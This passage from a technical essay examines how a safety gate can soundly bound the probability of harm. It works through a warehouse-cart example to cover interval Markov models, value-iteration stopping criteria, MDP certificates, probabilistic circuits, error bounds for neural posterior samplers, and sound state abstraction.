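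Intervals can also be needlessly pessimistic, because they ignore links between the entries. For example, people might come near often on busy days while the cart drives slowly, so that $a = 0.04$ and $b = 0.05$, while on quiet days $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.2$. The risk is then 0.00392 or 0.00398, but the interval model also allows for a busy day with fast driving and still gives 0.01568. Suilen and colleagues call the absence of such links rectangularity. It makes the interval calculation easy, because the verifier can choose the worst distribution for each state separately. Models with links can give tighter answers, but they don't allow this separate choice.

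### Stopping too early

For large models, checkers often use value iteration instead of solving the equations directly. They run the recursion with longer and longer deadlines until the values settle. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) reports that PRISM and Storm used this method by default and typically stopped when two successive sets of values differed by less than the desired accuracy. The values approach the true probability from below, so stopping too early underestimates the probability of harm.

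The error can be large. For example, at each step from clear, a cart might move near a person with probability 0.0001 and end its shift with probability 0.0000001. From near, it collides with probability 0.001 and otherwise returns to clear. The first update estimates the collision probability as 0 from clear and 0.001 from near. The second raises the estimate for clear to 0.0000001 and leaves near unchanged. Because neither value changed by more than one in ten million, a checker with a tolerance of one in a million stops and reports 0.0000001. The true probability is one half, because at each step from clear the cart is as likely to approach someone and then hit them, $0.0001 \times 0.001$, as to end its shift. A test based on relative change, with the same tolerance, would run longer but still stop at about 0.08.

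Interval iteration fixes this by adding a second calculation that approaches the answer from above. The interval surrounds the answer, and the entries of the table can still be exact. The second calculation starts from 1 in every state from which a collision is possible and applies the same update. After two updates, the range for clear is about 0.0000001 to 0.9999998, which is wide enough to show that the calculation has barely begun. Narrowing the range to one in a million takes about 70 million updates, which is easy for a model with four states. A gate with a ceiling of 0.6 could open after about 8 million updates, when the upper value falls below the ceiling. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) reports that nobody had a valid stopping rule for this problem until a few years earlier, and that all the tools relied on tests "without any actual guarantees".

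In an MDP, the upper value can stop decreasing before it reaches the true probability. If the cart can wait in the clear state forever, an upper value of 1 there stays at 1, because each update takes the maximum over the actions and waiting gives 1. Interval iteration therefore first merges sets of states in which the process can remain forever.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines the two kinds of interval by computing lower and upper values for the probability of meeting a specification when the entries of the table are themselves uncertain. To make the upper value converge, it multiplies that value by a factor below 1 at each update, which can push it below the true probability. With a factor of 0.999, a state that leads to success or failure with equal probability gets an upper value of 0.4995 instead of 0.5. The lower value has no such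 factor, and it is the one a gate needs for the probability of staying safe.

A finite calculation with fractions can sometimes provide only bounds. If the cart and a forklift driver choose their moves at the same time, the model becomes a concurrent game, and *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) points out that the exact value of such a game can be irrational.

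### Certificates for Markov decision processes

Even with a valid stopping rule, a large program like a model checker may contain bugs or accumulate rounding errors. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, developed certificates that let a much simpler program check the result. To prove an upper limit on the probability of harm, the certificate needs only one number for each state. The simpler program applies one Bellman update to these numbers and confirms that none increases.

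For the cart whose shift ends with probability 0.01, one valid certificate assigns 0.2 to clear, 0.3 to near, 1 to collision and 0 to the end of the shift. The update gives

$$0.97 \times 0.2 + 0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.2 \le 0.2, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28 \le 0.3.$$

This proves that the probability of a collision from clear is at most 0.2, which is consistent with the exact value of 1/6. The proof is by induction on the deadline. With no steps left, the certificate's numbers are at least as large as the true probabilities. If this holds for $k$ steps, then by the update it also holds for $k+1$. The numbers are therefore upper bounds for every deadline, and so also for a run with no deadline.

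Lower limits are harder to certify than upper limits. Assigning 1 to every state passes the reversed test, because the update leaves all the numbers unchanged. The certificate therefore also needs evidence that the process can reach the target. A gate that caps the probability of harm needs only the upper limit.

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and wrote a separate checker that uses exact fractions. They proved the checker correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because rounding made some of the numbers increase slightly. Rounding in the safe direction and averaging each update with the previous values reduced these failures. For 396 of 447 benchmark problems, an exact method or the improved interval iteration produced a valid certificate.

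Producing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually exceeded the 15-minute limit above 10 million states. The verified checker usually took at most 30 seconds for a million states. Its input is the full list of transitions, and nobody has verified the software that produces this list from a readable PRISM program. An auditor who approves the program therefore still has to trust that software.

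### Why inference is hard in general

Ten million states is a small number, since 24 yes-or-no variables have almost 17 million combinations. A Bayesian network avoids listing the combinations by giving each variable a small table of its probabilities for each setting of a few other variables. A network of 100 yes-or-no variables, each depending on at most three others, needs at most 800 numbers to assign a probability to each of about $10^{30}$ combinations. But the probability of harm is still a sum over combinations, and no known method computes such sums quickly for every network.

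Exact inference in a probabilistic network is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. For any formula with $n$ yes-or-no variables, we can build a network that flips a fair coin for each variable and then computes whether the formula is true. The probability that it is true equals the number of solutions divided by $2^n$, so computing this probability exactly also gives the number of solutions.

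Approximating the probability is still difficult. An estimate within a fixed factor of the true probability is zero exactly when the formula has no solutions, so computing it also decides whether the formula has a solution. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem, and no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

A fixed absolute error, such as 0.01, is achievable by simulation as long as the model doesn't have to take account of data. But a posterior is by definition conditional on data, and conditioning brings the difficulty back. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, use a construction that makes this clear. Add a switch to the coins and suppose the data establish that one of two things happened:

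- The switch is on and the formula is true.
- The switch is off and every coin shows "yes".

If the formula has no solutions, the probability that the switch is on is 0. If it has at least one, the probability is at least one half, because each solution is as likely as the single case with the switch off. Any estimate with an error below one quarter is then enough to tell whether the formula has a solution.

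Leland and Choi also prove that, for any kind of model whose marginals are easy to compute, it is NP-hard to construct one within a small distance of an arbitrary given distribution. A marginal is the probability of particular values for some of the variables, with the others summed out. Choosing a form that makes such questions easy to answer therefore moves the difficulty to building the model. These are worst-case results, though, and a real warehouse may have a structure that makes both tasks manageable.

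### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit is a model whose structure guarantees that marginal probabilities can be computed quickly. It builds a distribution over many variables from three kinds of node. A leaf holds a distribution over one variable, a product node multiplies the distributions below it, and a sum node takes a weighted average of those below it.

For example, a sum node could give weight 0.2 to a wet floor and 0.8 to a dry one. Below it, each product node combines a leaf for whether someone is in the aisle with a leaf for whether the cart needs a long stopping distance:

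| Floor | Weight | Person in aisle | Long stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dry | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The probability of both dangers together is $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.054$. To get the probability of a long stop, whether or not someone is in the aisle, the verifier replaces the leaves for the person with 1 and evaluates the circuit again, which gives $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.14$. The probability that someone is in the aisle when the cart needs a long stop is therefore $0.054 / 0.14 \approx 0.39$.

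This shortcut requires the circuit to be decomposable and smooth. In a decomposable circuit, the branches below a product node share no variables, so the sum of a product equals the product of separate sums, $\sum_{x,y} f(x)\,g(y) = \sum_x f(x) \sum_y g(y)$. This would fail if both factors depended on $x$. In a smooth circuit, all branches below a sum node cover the same variables. A circuit with both properties can sum out any subset of its variables in time proportional to its size, as *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) explains. According to *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026), inference is generally intractable for most other probabilistic models, including Bayesian networks, probabilistic programs and diffusion-type models.

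The guarantee may not cover every question a safety specification needs answered. Independent fair coins form a simple circuit, but computing the probability that they satisfy an arbitrary formula still requires counting the outcomes that satisfy it. Harm therefore has to be one of the circuit's variables or a simple combination of their values. Someone could build a complicated definition of harm into the circuit, but *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) warns that the circuit's size can grow exponentially with the formula.

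Finding the most probable combination of values, rather than summing over combinations, requires a circuit that is also deterministic, meaning that at most one branch below each sum node gives a non-zero probability to any complete assignment. Leland and Choi describe a family of distributions over $n^2$ variables that decomposable circuits can represent with size proportional to $n^2$, but a circuit that is also deterministic needs exponential size even to approximate them closely. This matters for a verifier that must find Bengio's cautious theory, because that theory is defined by a maximum rather than an average.

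### What circuits give up

The main drawback of circuits is that they model complicated data less accurately than neural networks do. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits with transformers as predictors of text and identifies two causes.

A circuit's prediction for the next token is a weighted average of a fixed set of distributions. The average can give a token more than half the probability only if one of those distributions does, and no distribution can do so for two tokens. With 128 distributions, at most 128 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,257 can ever receive a probability above one half. Replacing the average with a softmax output, as in a language model, closed much of the gap, but the predictor is then no longer a weighted sum and loses the structure that made its marginals easy to compute.

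The other cause is that these circuits combine variables in a fixed order, whereas attention lets a transformer vary which parts of the text it combines. Zhao and colleagues tested a circuit arranged for dependencies between neighbouring tokens. On data with such dependencies, its prediction loss was 3.16, close to the transformer's 3.02. On data with distant dependencies, its loss rose to 6.30, while the transformer's stayed at 3.02. Combining circuits with different arrangements helped on artificial data but made almost no difference on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

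Larger circuits have narrowed the gap. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, replaced the dense tables of weights in sum nodes with a sparse structure. For $h$ hidden states, this cuts the number of operations per token from $h^2$ to about $2h^{3/2}$, which let them increase $h$ from about 33,000 to 524,000 on character-level text. Lower scores are better in all three of these tests:

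| Test | Earlier circuit | New circuit | Best neural model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text8, bits per character | 1.69 | 1.57 | at most 1.47 |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 321 | 190 | at most 40 |
| ImageNet at 32×32 pixels, bits per dimension | 5.08 | 4.62 | 3.72 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing, so the gap on longer text remains large.

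Making circuits larger probably won't close the gap on its own. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (2026) reports that researchers can now train circuits with millions of parameters, but that the gains from adding components level off. Shao and Liu (2026), in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, measured this on small crops of photographs. Doubling the number of hidden states allows a circuit to represent up to one more bit of dependence between two parts of an image, but on average each doubling added only 0.23 bits. With 2,048 states, the circuits captured 3.62 bits of a possible 11, while the photographs contained an estimated 8.37 bits or more. Better starting points for training improved the results, so part of the shortfall comes from training, not from the circuits' form.

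Ignoring dependence between events is a serious fault in a world model, because accidents often require several things to go wrong together. In the wet-floor example, the probability of a person in the aisle is 0.18 and the probability of a long stop is 0.14. A model that treated these events as independent would put the chance of both at about 0.025, less than half the correct value of 0.054.

### The number from a neural sampler

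A neural posterior sampler can learn dependencies that today's circuits miss. One forward pass through Bengio's predictor gives its estimate $Q(H \mid x)$ exactly, apart from rounding, but that estimate is not a bound on the posterior. If $Q$ is 0.0005 and the ceiling is 0.001, the posterior could still be 0.05. A gate could safely use $Q + \delta$ if someone proved that the error on this query was at most $\delta$, but limited data and imperfect training leave $\delta$ unknown.

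Better training cannot remove the error on every query. The question about the switch and the coins is about the probability of one statement given another, and a general predictor accepts such questions. A network that always answered them to within one quarter, in a single short pass, would solve satisfiability. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible for long formulas with a network of feasible size. If they are right, any practical predictor is badly wrong on some questions, and its output does not show which ones. Questions about carts may be much easier than these artificial ones, but that would have to be proved.

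Defining $Q$ as the world model would remove this error by definition, but the network's answers could still be inconsistent with one another. With a Markov chain or a circuit, every valid way of computing a probability gives the same result.

If an explicit model exists, a network can help with verification without its probabilities having to be trusted. For example, it could propose 0.2 and 0.3 as a certificate for the cart, and the checker could verify them with only two lines of arithmetic.

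## What sampling can and cannot guarantee

Without an explicit table to solve, a verifier can draw theories from a neural posterior sampler, simulate a proposed action under each one and count how often harm occurs. The resulting estimate can be wrong because the verifier draws too few samples, because the sampler's distribution differs from the posterior, or because the posterior differs from the actual warehouse. Drawing more samples reduces only the first error, and more training can reduce only the second. The third depends on the prior and the data. Even if a verifier accepts the posterior as its world model, it still has to deal with the first two errors.

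### How many draws a small probability needs

Suppose each independent draw ends in harm with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no harm in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$. A verifier that has seen none can rule out, with 95% confidence, every $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. To rule out everything above a ceiling $p$, it therefore needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

| Ceiling | Draws without harm | Time at one millisecond per draw |
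|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | 3 seconds |
| $10^{-6}$ | about 3 million | 50 minutes |
| $10^{-9}$ | about 3 billion | 35 days |

One harmful draw raises the second figure from 3 million draws to about 4.7 million. Higher confidence requires comparatively few extra draws. If a gate makes 1,000 decisions and should have at most a 5% chance of any error from sampling, it needs 99.995% confidence in each decision. For a ceiling of one in a million, that takes about 10 million draws per decision.

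The verifier could compute each sampled theory's probability of harm directly instead of simulating an outcome. This usually makes the estimate less noisy, but it does not improve the worst case. A theory with a posterior probability of two in a million might predict that harm is certain, and the verifier would still need well over a million draws to have a good chance of sampling it.

### Importance sampling

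Importance sampling reduces the number of draws by deliberately drawing dangerous cases too often and then correcting for it. The verifier draws theories from a proposal distribution $g$ and weights each one by how much more or less probable it is under the posterior:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(\tau_i \mid D)}{g(\tau_i)}\, h_{\tau_i}, \qquad \tau_i \sim g.$$

In the earlier example of a new route for the cart, the blind-corner theory has a posterior of 0.001 and predicts harm with probability 0.5, while the clear-route theory predicts almost none. If $g$ draws each theory half the time, each draw of the blind-corner theory gets a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$ and contributes $0.002 \times 0.5 = 0.001$ to the sum. The average is about 0.0005, which matches the probability of harm under the posterior. With 1,000 draws from $g$, the standard error is about 3% of the answer,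 whereas with 1,000 draws from the posterior it is about as large as the answer.

To calculate the weights, the verifier must be able to compute the probability of each drawn theory under both distributions, so a black-box simulator that only generates outcomes is not enough. The posterior contains a sum that is infeasible to compute, but the verifier can use the reward $R(\tau)$, the prior times the likelihood, instead of the posterior and divide by the total weight. A GFlowNet can supply $g$. Its probability of producing a given object is the average of $P_F(\text{path})/P_B(\text{path} \mid \text{object})$ over paths drawn from the backward policy, as da Silva, Alves and colleagues explain in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (2025).

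A verifier can therefore use a trained sampler as the proposal and use the weights to correct for theories the sampler draws too often or too rarely, but not for theories it never draws. The weights must also come from a source other than the network being examined. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues averages over latent statements and takes their probabilities from the predictor, so reweighting by those probabilities would not correct the predictor's errors.

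### When the sampler differs from the posterior

The usual measure of a sampler's error is its total variation distance from the posterior,

$$d = \frac{1}{2} \sum_\tau \left| q(\tau \mid D) - P(\tau \mid D) \right|,$$

which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Since each $h_\tau$ lies between 0 and 1, the average probability of harm under the sampler differs from the average under the posterior by at most $d$. A verifier that knew $d$ could add it to the sampler's average and obtain a sound bound on the posterior probability of harm.

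A sampler with a small $d$ can still miss most of the danger. One that never proposes the blind corner has a $d$ of only 0.001, yet it puts the probability of harm at 0.000001 instead of 0.0005. Adding $d$ to this estimate gives 0.001001, which is just above the ceiling of 0.001 and would keep the cart off the route. But the verifier needs the value of $d$ to do this, and watching the sampler does not reveal it. Even a perfect sampler has a 37% chance of never proposing the blind corner in 1,000 draws, so its output often looks exactly like the defective sampler's.

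For a ceiling of one in a million, $d$ must be below one in a million. Researchers have measured $d$ for trained GFlowNets only on tasks small enough that the right distribution can be computed or estimated, and the errors are far larger than one in a million.

### Measured errors of trained samplers

da Silva and colleagues first examined how a fault in one place affects the finished sampler. They took a perfectly balanced network and sent extra flow, a fraction $\delta$ of the total, down one branch. This gives a total variation distance of at most $\delta/(1+\delta)$, or about 0.09 if the extra flow is 10%. In a regular tree, faults near the start of construction can do the most damage, because more finished objects lie downstream.

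Some faults come from the network's architecture, and training cannot remove them. Graph neural networks, often used when the sampled objects are graphs, cannot tell certain edges apart. In small tests, a sampler added one edge to an eight-node graph, with target probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 for the two possible results. The standard sampler gave each result probability 0.5 throughout training, a total variation distance of 0.4 from the target. A variant that also used the graph each edge would produce learned the right probabilities. *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) proves that another remedy, attaching random numbers to the nodes, lets such samplers approximate any distribution over graphs built edge by edge. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training still has to find them.

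Common ways of scoring samplers can miss large errors. One popular score divides the average reward of the sampler's output by the average under the target and caps the result at 100%. da Silva and colleagues tested two sampler variants whose training objective leads to the wrong distribution, and both scored 100% on every task they were tried on. A sampler trained with the correct objective scored between 81% and 97%. Drawing high-reward objects too often raises the score, so a posterior sampler that drew too few improbable theories could still score very well.

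Their alternative compares the sampler with the target on small random subsets of objects. Within a subset only the ratios of rewards matter, which avoids the infeasible sum. The resulting estimate had a rank correlation with the true total variation distance of 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and it was up to a thousand times faster to compute. It works well for comparing samplers, but it cannot certify a very small $d$. One term in its statistical guarantee is $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/m}$ for $m$ subsets, where $\delta$ is now the chance that the guarantee fails. Reducing that term to one in a million at 95% confidence takes about 6 trillion subsets, and another term grows with the number of possible objects.

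Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues compared training methods in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026). One of their tasks is a four-dimensional grid in which nearly all the reward is split equally among 16 corner regions. They drew 100,000 samples from each trained sampler and compared the sample frequencies with the target distribution, averaging over five training runs. The table converts their results to total variation distances. The last row, calculated from the reward function, is the distance a perfect sampler would show from sampling noise alone.

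| Training method | 16 points per side | 32 points per side |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Flow matching | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Detailed balance | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Perfect sampler | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Flow matching imposes the GFlowNet condition on single states, detailed balance on single steps, and trajectory balance on whole paths. On the larger grid, trajectory balance and flow matching had an error of $15/16$, or 0.94, in every run, as a sampler would if it found only one of the sixteen corners. Detailed balance and the new method had errors within a few hundredths of zero. That is good for a sampler, but 100,000 samples spread over more than 65,000 rewarded points are too few to detect an error of 0.001. A verifier that had to add 0.02 to every estimate to allow for error could never approve an action under a ceiling of 0.001.

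### Why a low training loss is not enough

The training loss is an average over the paths drawn in training, so a theory those paths rarely reach contributes almost nothing to it. Suppose a sampler gives the blind corner a probability of $10^{-9}$ instead of 0.001 and fits the clear route perfectly. The loss on the blind-corner path is the squared logarithm of a millionfold error, about 191. But if training uses the sampler's own draws, that path comes up on average once in a billion draws, and the average loss is about 0.0000002. The sampler therefore appears to have converged, even though it underestimates the harm by a factor of 500.

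Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a bound that makes this dependence explicit. They bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, in both directions. Combined with a standard inequality between the two measures, their theorem for trajectory balance implies

$$d \le \sqrt{\frac{C L}{2}}.$$

Here $L$ is half the average loss, and $C$ is the coverage ratio, which is the largest value, over all paths, of a path's share of the sampler's total error divided by its share of the training draws. In the blind-corner example, the theory accounts for half the total error and a billionth of the draws, so $C$ is 500 million. The bound on $d$ is then about 5, which is useless because $d$ cannot exceed 1. If the theory never appears in the training draws, $C$ is infinite. Computing $C$ would require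 knowing where the sampler is wrong, which is what the verifier is meant to determine.

Lei and colleagues avoid the coverage ratio by assuming a limit on the loss of every path. If no path has a loss above $c^2$, then $d \le 1 - e^{-2c}$. If $c = 0.1$, every path's probability is right to within about 10%, but the bound still allows a $d$ of 0.18. Guaranteeing a $d$ of at most one in a million requires a $c$ of about 0.0000005, and nobody can check that every path of a large model meets that limit.

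Adding random steps during training helps coverage, but often not enough. In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) trained a sampler this way on a target made of two rings. It put most of its probability on the nearer ring, since neither its own policy nor the random steps were likely to reach the farther one. Poor coverage can even make training look more stable. On the large grid, Lei and colleagues saw fewer sudden jumps in the loss under trajectory balance and flow matching because those samplers rarely visited a second corner, where the losses were high.

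Dall'Antonia and colleagues' remedy is a second sampler that searches for high-reward objects to which the main sampler gives too little probability. The main sampler then trains on these objects. They prove that if both samplers have collapsed onto the same region, training pushes the second one out of it. Their method fitted the rings and a small grid better than earlier methods.

### Lower bounds are easier than upper bounds

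Let $Z = \sum_\tau R(\tau)$ be the total reward over all theories $\tau$, and let $Z_H = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,h_\tau$ be the same sum with each theory's reward weighted by $h_\tau$, the probability of harm under that theory. The posterior probability of harm is $Z_H/Z$. To prove that this probability is small, a verifier needs a lower bound on $Z$ and an upper bound on $Z_H$. Sampling gives the lower bound fairly easily.

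If $\tau$ comes from a proposal $g$ that can produce every theory, then $\hat Z = R(\tau)/g(\tau)$ is an unbiased estimate of $Z$, which means that its average over many draws is exactly $Z$. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative has a chance of at most $\delta$ of reaching $1/\delta$ times its average. So with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$Z \ge \delta \hat Z.$$

At 95% confidence, $Z$ is at least a twentieth of the estimate, whatever the proposal.

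No such argument gives an upper bound, because an unbiased estimate can be far too low nearly all the time. If the rewards are scaled so that $Z = 1$ and the proposal draws the blind corner once in a billion draws, nearly every draw gives an estimate of $Z_H$ of about 0.000001, and one in a billion gives 500,000. The average is the correct 0.0005, but a verifier that makes 1,000 draws will almost certainly report 0.000001.

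An exact draw from the posterior would help. If $\tau$ has exactly the probability $R(\tau)/Z$, the average of $g(\tau)/R(\tau)$ is

$$\sum_\tau \frac{R(\tau)}{Z} \cdot \frac{g(\tau)}{R(\tau)} = \frac{1}{Z}.$$

Markov's inequality now gives a lower bound on $1/Z$, and therefore an upper bound on $Z$. The same method bounds $Z_H$ from above if the draw comes from the posterior restricted to harm, in which each theory has probability $R(\tau)\,h_\tau/Z_H$. But exact draws are what the neural sampler was supposed to approximate. A certificate by Lei and colleagues has the same requirement. It takes $m$ paths from the true target and $n$ from the sampler, and if every path has a loss of at most $c^2$, then with confidence $1-2\alpha$

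$$d \le e^{2c} - 1 + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{m} + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}.$$

Paths from the sampler show where it puts too much probability, but only paths from the target reliably show where it puts too little. Even with zero loss, certifying a $d$ of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about 7.4 million paths of each kind. Lei and colleagues could draw from the true target on their artificial tasks. For a task with 268 million RNA sequences, they substituted the 10,000 highest-reward sequences they had found, so the certificate covers only those. A similar list of the most probable theories could easily leave out the blind corner.

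Sequential Monte Carlo approaches a difficult distribution in stages. It starts with a population of theories drawn from the prior and introduces the data a little at a time. At each stage it weights the theories by how well they predict the new data, copies the successful ones, drops the others and makes random changes to keep the population varied. The product of the average weights from each stage is an unbiased estimate of $Z$, and it usually varies far less than an estimate made with a single large correction.

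The same idea works for rare accidents. If a collision has probability $10^{-6}$, a verifier might divide the approach to it into six stages, each with a one in ten chance of following from the last. In the ideal case, 1,000 simulations per stage, or 6,000 in total, estimate the probability to within about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million simulations for the same precision. But the method needs accidents with recognisable stages. When someone steps out from behind a blind corner, there is no earlier sign that the algorithm can use to select the simulations closer to a collision.

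Bidirectional Monte Carlo combines a forward run, which gives a lower bound on $Z$, with a reverse run that starts from an exact posterior draw and gives an upper bound. If the bounds are close, both are accurate. Developers can get an exact draw by sampling a theory from the prior and generating records from it, because that theory is then an exact draw from the posterior given those records. This lets them test a sampler on thousands of simulated warehouses. They have no exact draw for the real warehouse's records, so they must assume that the sampler works as well there as it did in the tests.

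We can find a sound upper bound on $Z_H$ without exact draws. When the data are discrete, no theory can give them a probability above 1, so the theories a search has missed contribute at most their combined prior probability. But the likelihoods of real data are tiny. If the best theory gives each of 1,000 observations a probability of 0.9, its likelihood is about $10^{-46}$. For a ceiling of 0.001, the search would have to account for all but about $10^{-49}$ of the prior. A better bound requires some knowledge of the theories' structure, such as a proof that a whole class of them predicts the data badly.

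### Does an asymptotic guarantee count?

No finite bound is available, so supporters of neural samplers rely on convergence. Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor approaches its target with more computation, without needing more data. Because the dataset and the prior fix the posterior, the question of whether a network will generalise to new situations becomes one of how well training has minimised its objective. In the earlier paper on harm bounds, Bengio and colleagues write that a verifier can "in principle" estimate the bounds, given enough computation to approximate the posterior, and they list imperfect estimates as an open problem.

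ARIA accepts asymptotically correct estimates if they involve adversarial training, and counts them as level 7 or higher on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of verifiers. Yet ARIA criticizes ordinary AI evaluations because a test that finds no problems gives very little confidence that none exist. An unfinished adversarial search has the same weakness, but to a lesser degree, because it is not limited to a fixed list of questions.

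The main objection is that nobody knows how far a given run is from the limit. A procedure could report zero harm for its first trillion steps, only then begin a correct calculation, and still have the same asymptotic guarantee. Real samplers do not behave this way, but the example shows that the guarantee alone does not bound the error of any number a gate will use.

A rate of convergence would answer the objection if someone could calculate it. Hu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the expected divergence after $T$ training steps is at most

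$$K\left(\bar\epsilon + \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

for some constant $K$. The term $\bar\epsilon$ limits the part of the error that the gradient cannot detect, and more training does not remove it. It is zero if the network is a table with a separate entry for every choice, which is impossible for any rich class of theories. For a neural network, nobody knows $K$ or $\bar\epsilon$, and the proof assumes that training covers every region where the sampler is wrong. Hu and colleagues say that coverage and their other conditions still need checking in practice, particularly for neural networks.

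Conformal prediction and PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds can replace some of these assumptions by using held-out data to calibrate a model's errors. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) derives PAC bounds for GFlowNets. Both methods typically limit the average error over cases like the held-out ones, but held-out data contain no examples of a harm that has never occurred.

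An asymptotic guarantee can justify choosing one training method over another, but it is a poor reason to open the gate. Closing the gate requires less, because a verifier that has found one dangerous theory can compare that theory's prior and likelihood directly with those of the best rival. This comparison is valid no matter how badly the sampler has converged.

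## Bounded state spaces and faithful simplification

A verifier that covers every state will include the one critical situation that a sampler can miss, but it can finish only if what it has to cover is limited. The limit may be on the number of states, the extent of a continuous space, or the length of time.

### What each limit gives the verifier

With finitely many states, a verifier can store one number for each state and update them all, as it does with the cart's table. It doesn't need a deadline, because it can find the probability of ever colliding by solving a finite set of equations.

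A warehouse floor 50 metres long has infinitely many positions, so no table can list them, but its limited size still helps a verifier. A grid can cover the floor with a finite number of cells, however small they are. Bound propagation also needs a limit on each input. If the risk varies continuously with position, some position on the floor has the highest risk, so the verifier has a worst case to find. On an endless floor, the risk might keep rising with distance and never reach a maximum.

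A deadline limits the number of updates, which can make a specification achievable. The cart in the original table is certain to collide eventually, but its risk over three steps is only 0.4%. A deadline can also limit the space. A cart with a top speed of 2 metres per second cannot get more than 20 metres from its start in ten seconds, even on an endless floor.

ARIA wants its modelling language to cover models without any of these limits, and asks only that countably many compact pieces cover the state space. This condition is weak but useful, because for any single probability distribution over such a space, some compact piece contains all but a tiny share of the probability. A verifier can analyse that piece and count everything outside it as harm. This can fail for a credal set, because a piece large enough for one distribution may be too small for another. ARIA asks less of the controllers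 it wants to train, which need to meet their safety guarantees only over a finite horizon.

### How fast the state space grows

Twenty carts with three states each have $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, joint states. In tests by Chatterjee and colleagues, attempts to produce a certificate usually timed out above 10 million states.

Grids grow just as fast. With 100 cells per dimension, the cart's position on the floor takes $10^4$ cells. Adding the cart's velocity and one person's position makes six dimensions and $10^{12}$ cells. The transition table is larger still, because it has a lower and an upper limit for every pair of cells. It needs up to $2 \times 10^8$ numbers per action in two dimensions and $2 \times 10^{24}$ in six.

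Many states differ only in ways that don't matter for the specification. Suppose the twenty carts are identical and move independently, and the specification only covers whether any of them collides. The model then only has to track how many carts are near a person and whether a collision has happened. That takes 21 states for the counts from zero to twenty, plus one state for "at least one collision". This 22-state model gives exactly the same three-step risk, about 7.6%, as the model with 3.5 billion states.

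If the carts have different brakes, it matters which of them are near a person, so the small model can no longer give exact probabilities. It can still give ranges that cover every case.

### Sound abstraction

A simplified model is a sound abstraction if its behaviours include every behaviour of the detailed one. Suppose a cart rolls toward a pallet. At each step it moves 1 metre with probability 0.9 or 2 metres with probability 0.1. The simplified model has one state, "close", for all distances from 1 to 4 metres, but the chance of hitting the pallet at the next step depends on the exact distance:

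| Distance in metres | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of contact at the next step | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The average of these numbers is 0.275. A model that used the average would badly understate the danger for a cart 1 metre away, which is certain to hit the pallet. A sound abstraction instead gives the range from 0 to 1. Any upper bound a verifier proves from that range also holds for the detailed model, but here the bound is 1, which is useless. If "close" is split so that 1 metre has its own state, that state has a contact probability of exactly 1, and the range for the other three distances shrinks to between 0 and 0.1.

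Dalrymple and colleagues define sound abstraction in a footnote. Let $f : X \to \Delta(X)$ describe the detailed dynamics and $g : A \to \Delta(A)$ the abstract dynamics. A relation $a : X \to \mathcal{P}(A)$ gives the abstract states that can stand for each detailed state. The abstraction is sound if

$$f \,; a \;\preceq\; a \,; g,$$

where the semicolon means "and then". The left side takes a detailed step and then simplifies the result, while the right side simplifies first and then takes an abstract step. The right side must allow everything that the left side can produce. For a cart 2 metres away, the left side gives "contact" with probability 0.1 and "close" with probability 0.9. On the right side, the unsplit "close" state allows any probability of contact, including 0.1. (In the footnote, $g$ returns a single distribution, so any leeway has to come from $a$. Interval models put the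 leeway in $g$, by letting it return a set of distributions.)

The simplification must also respect the specification. If a cell of the warehouse floor lies partly inside a shelf, the verifier cannot count the cell as free of collisions.

### From a continuous system to a table of intervals

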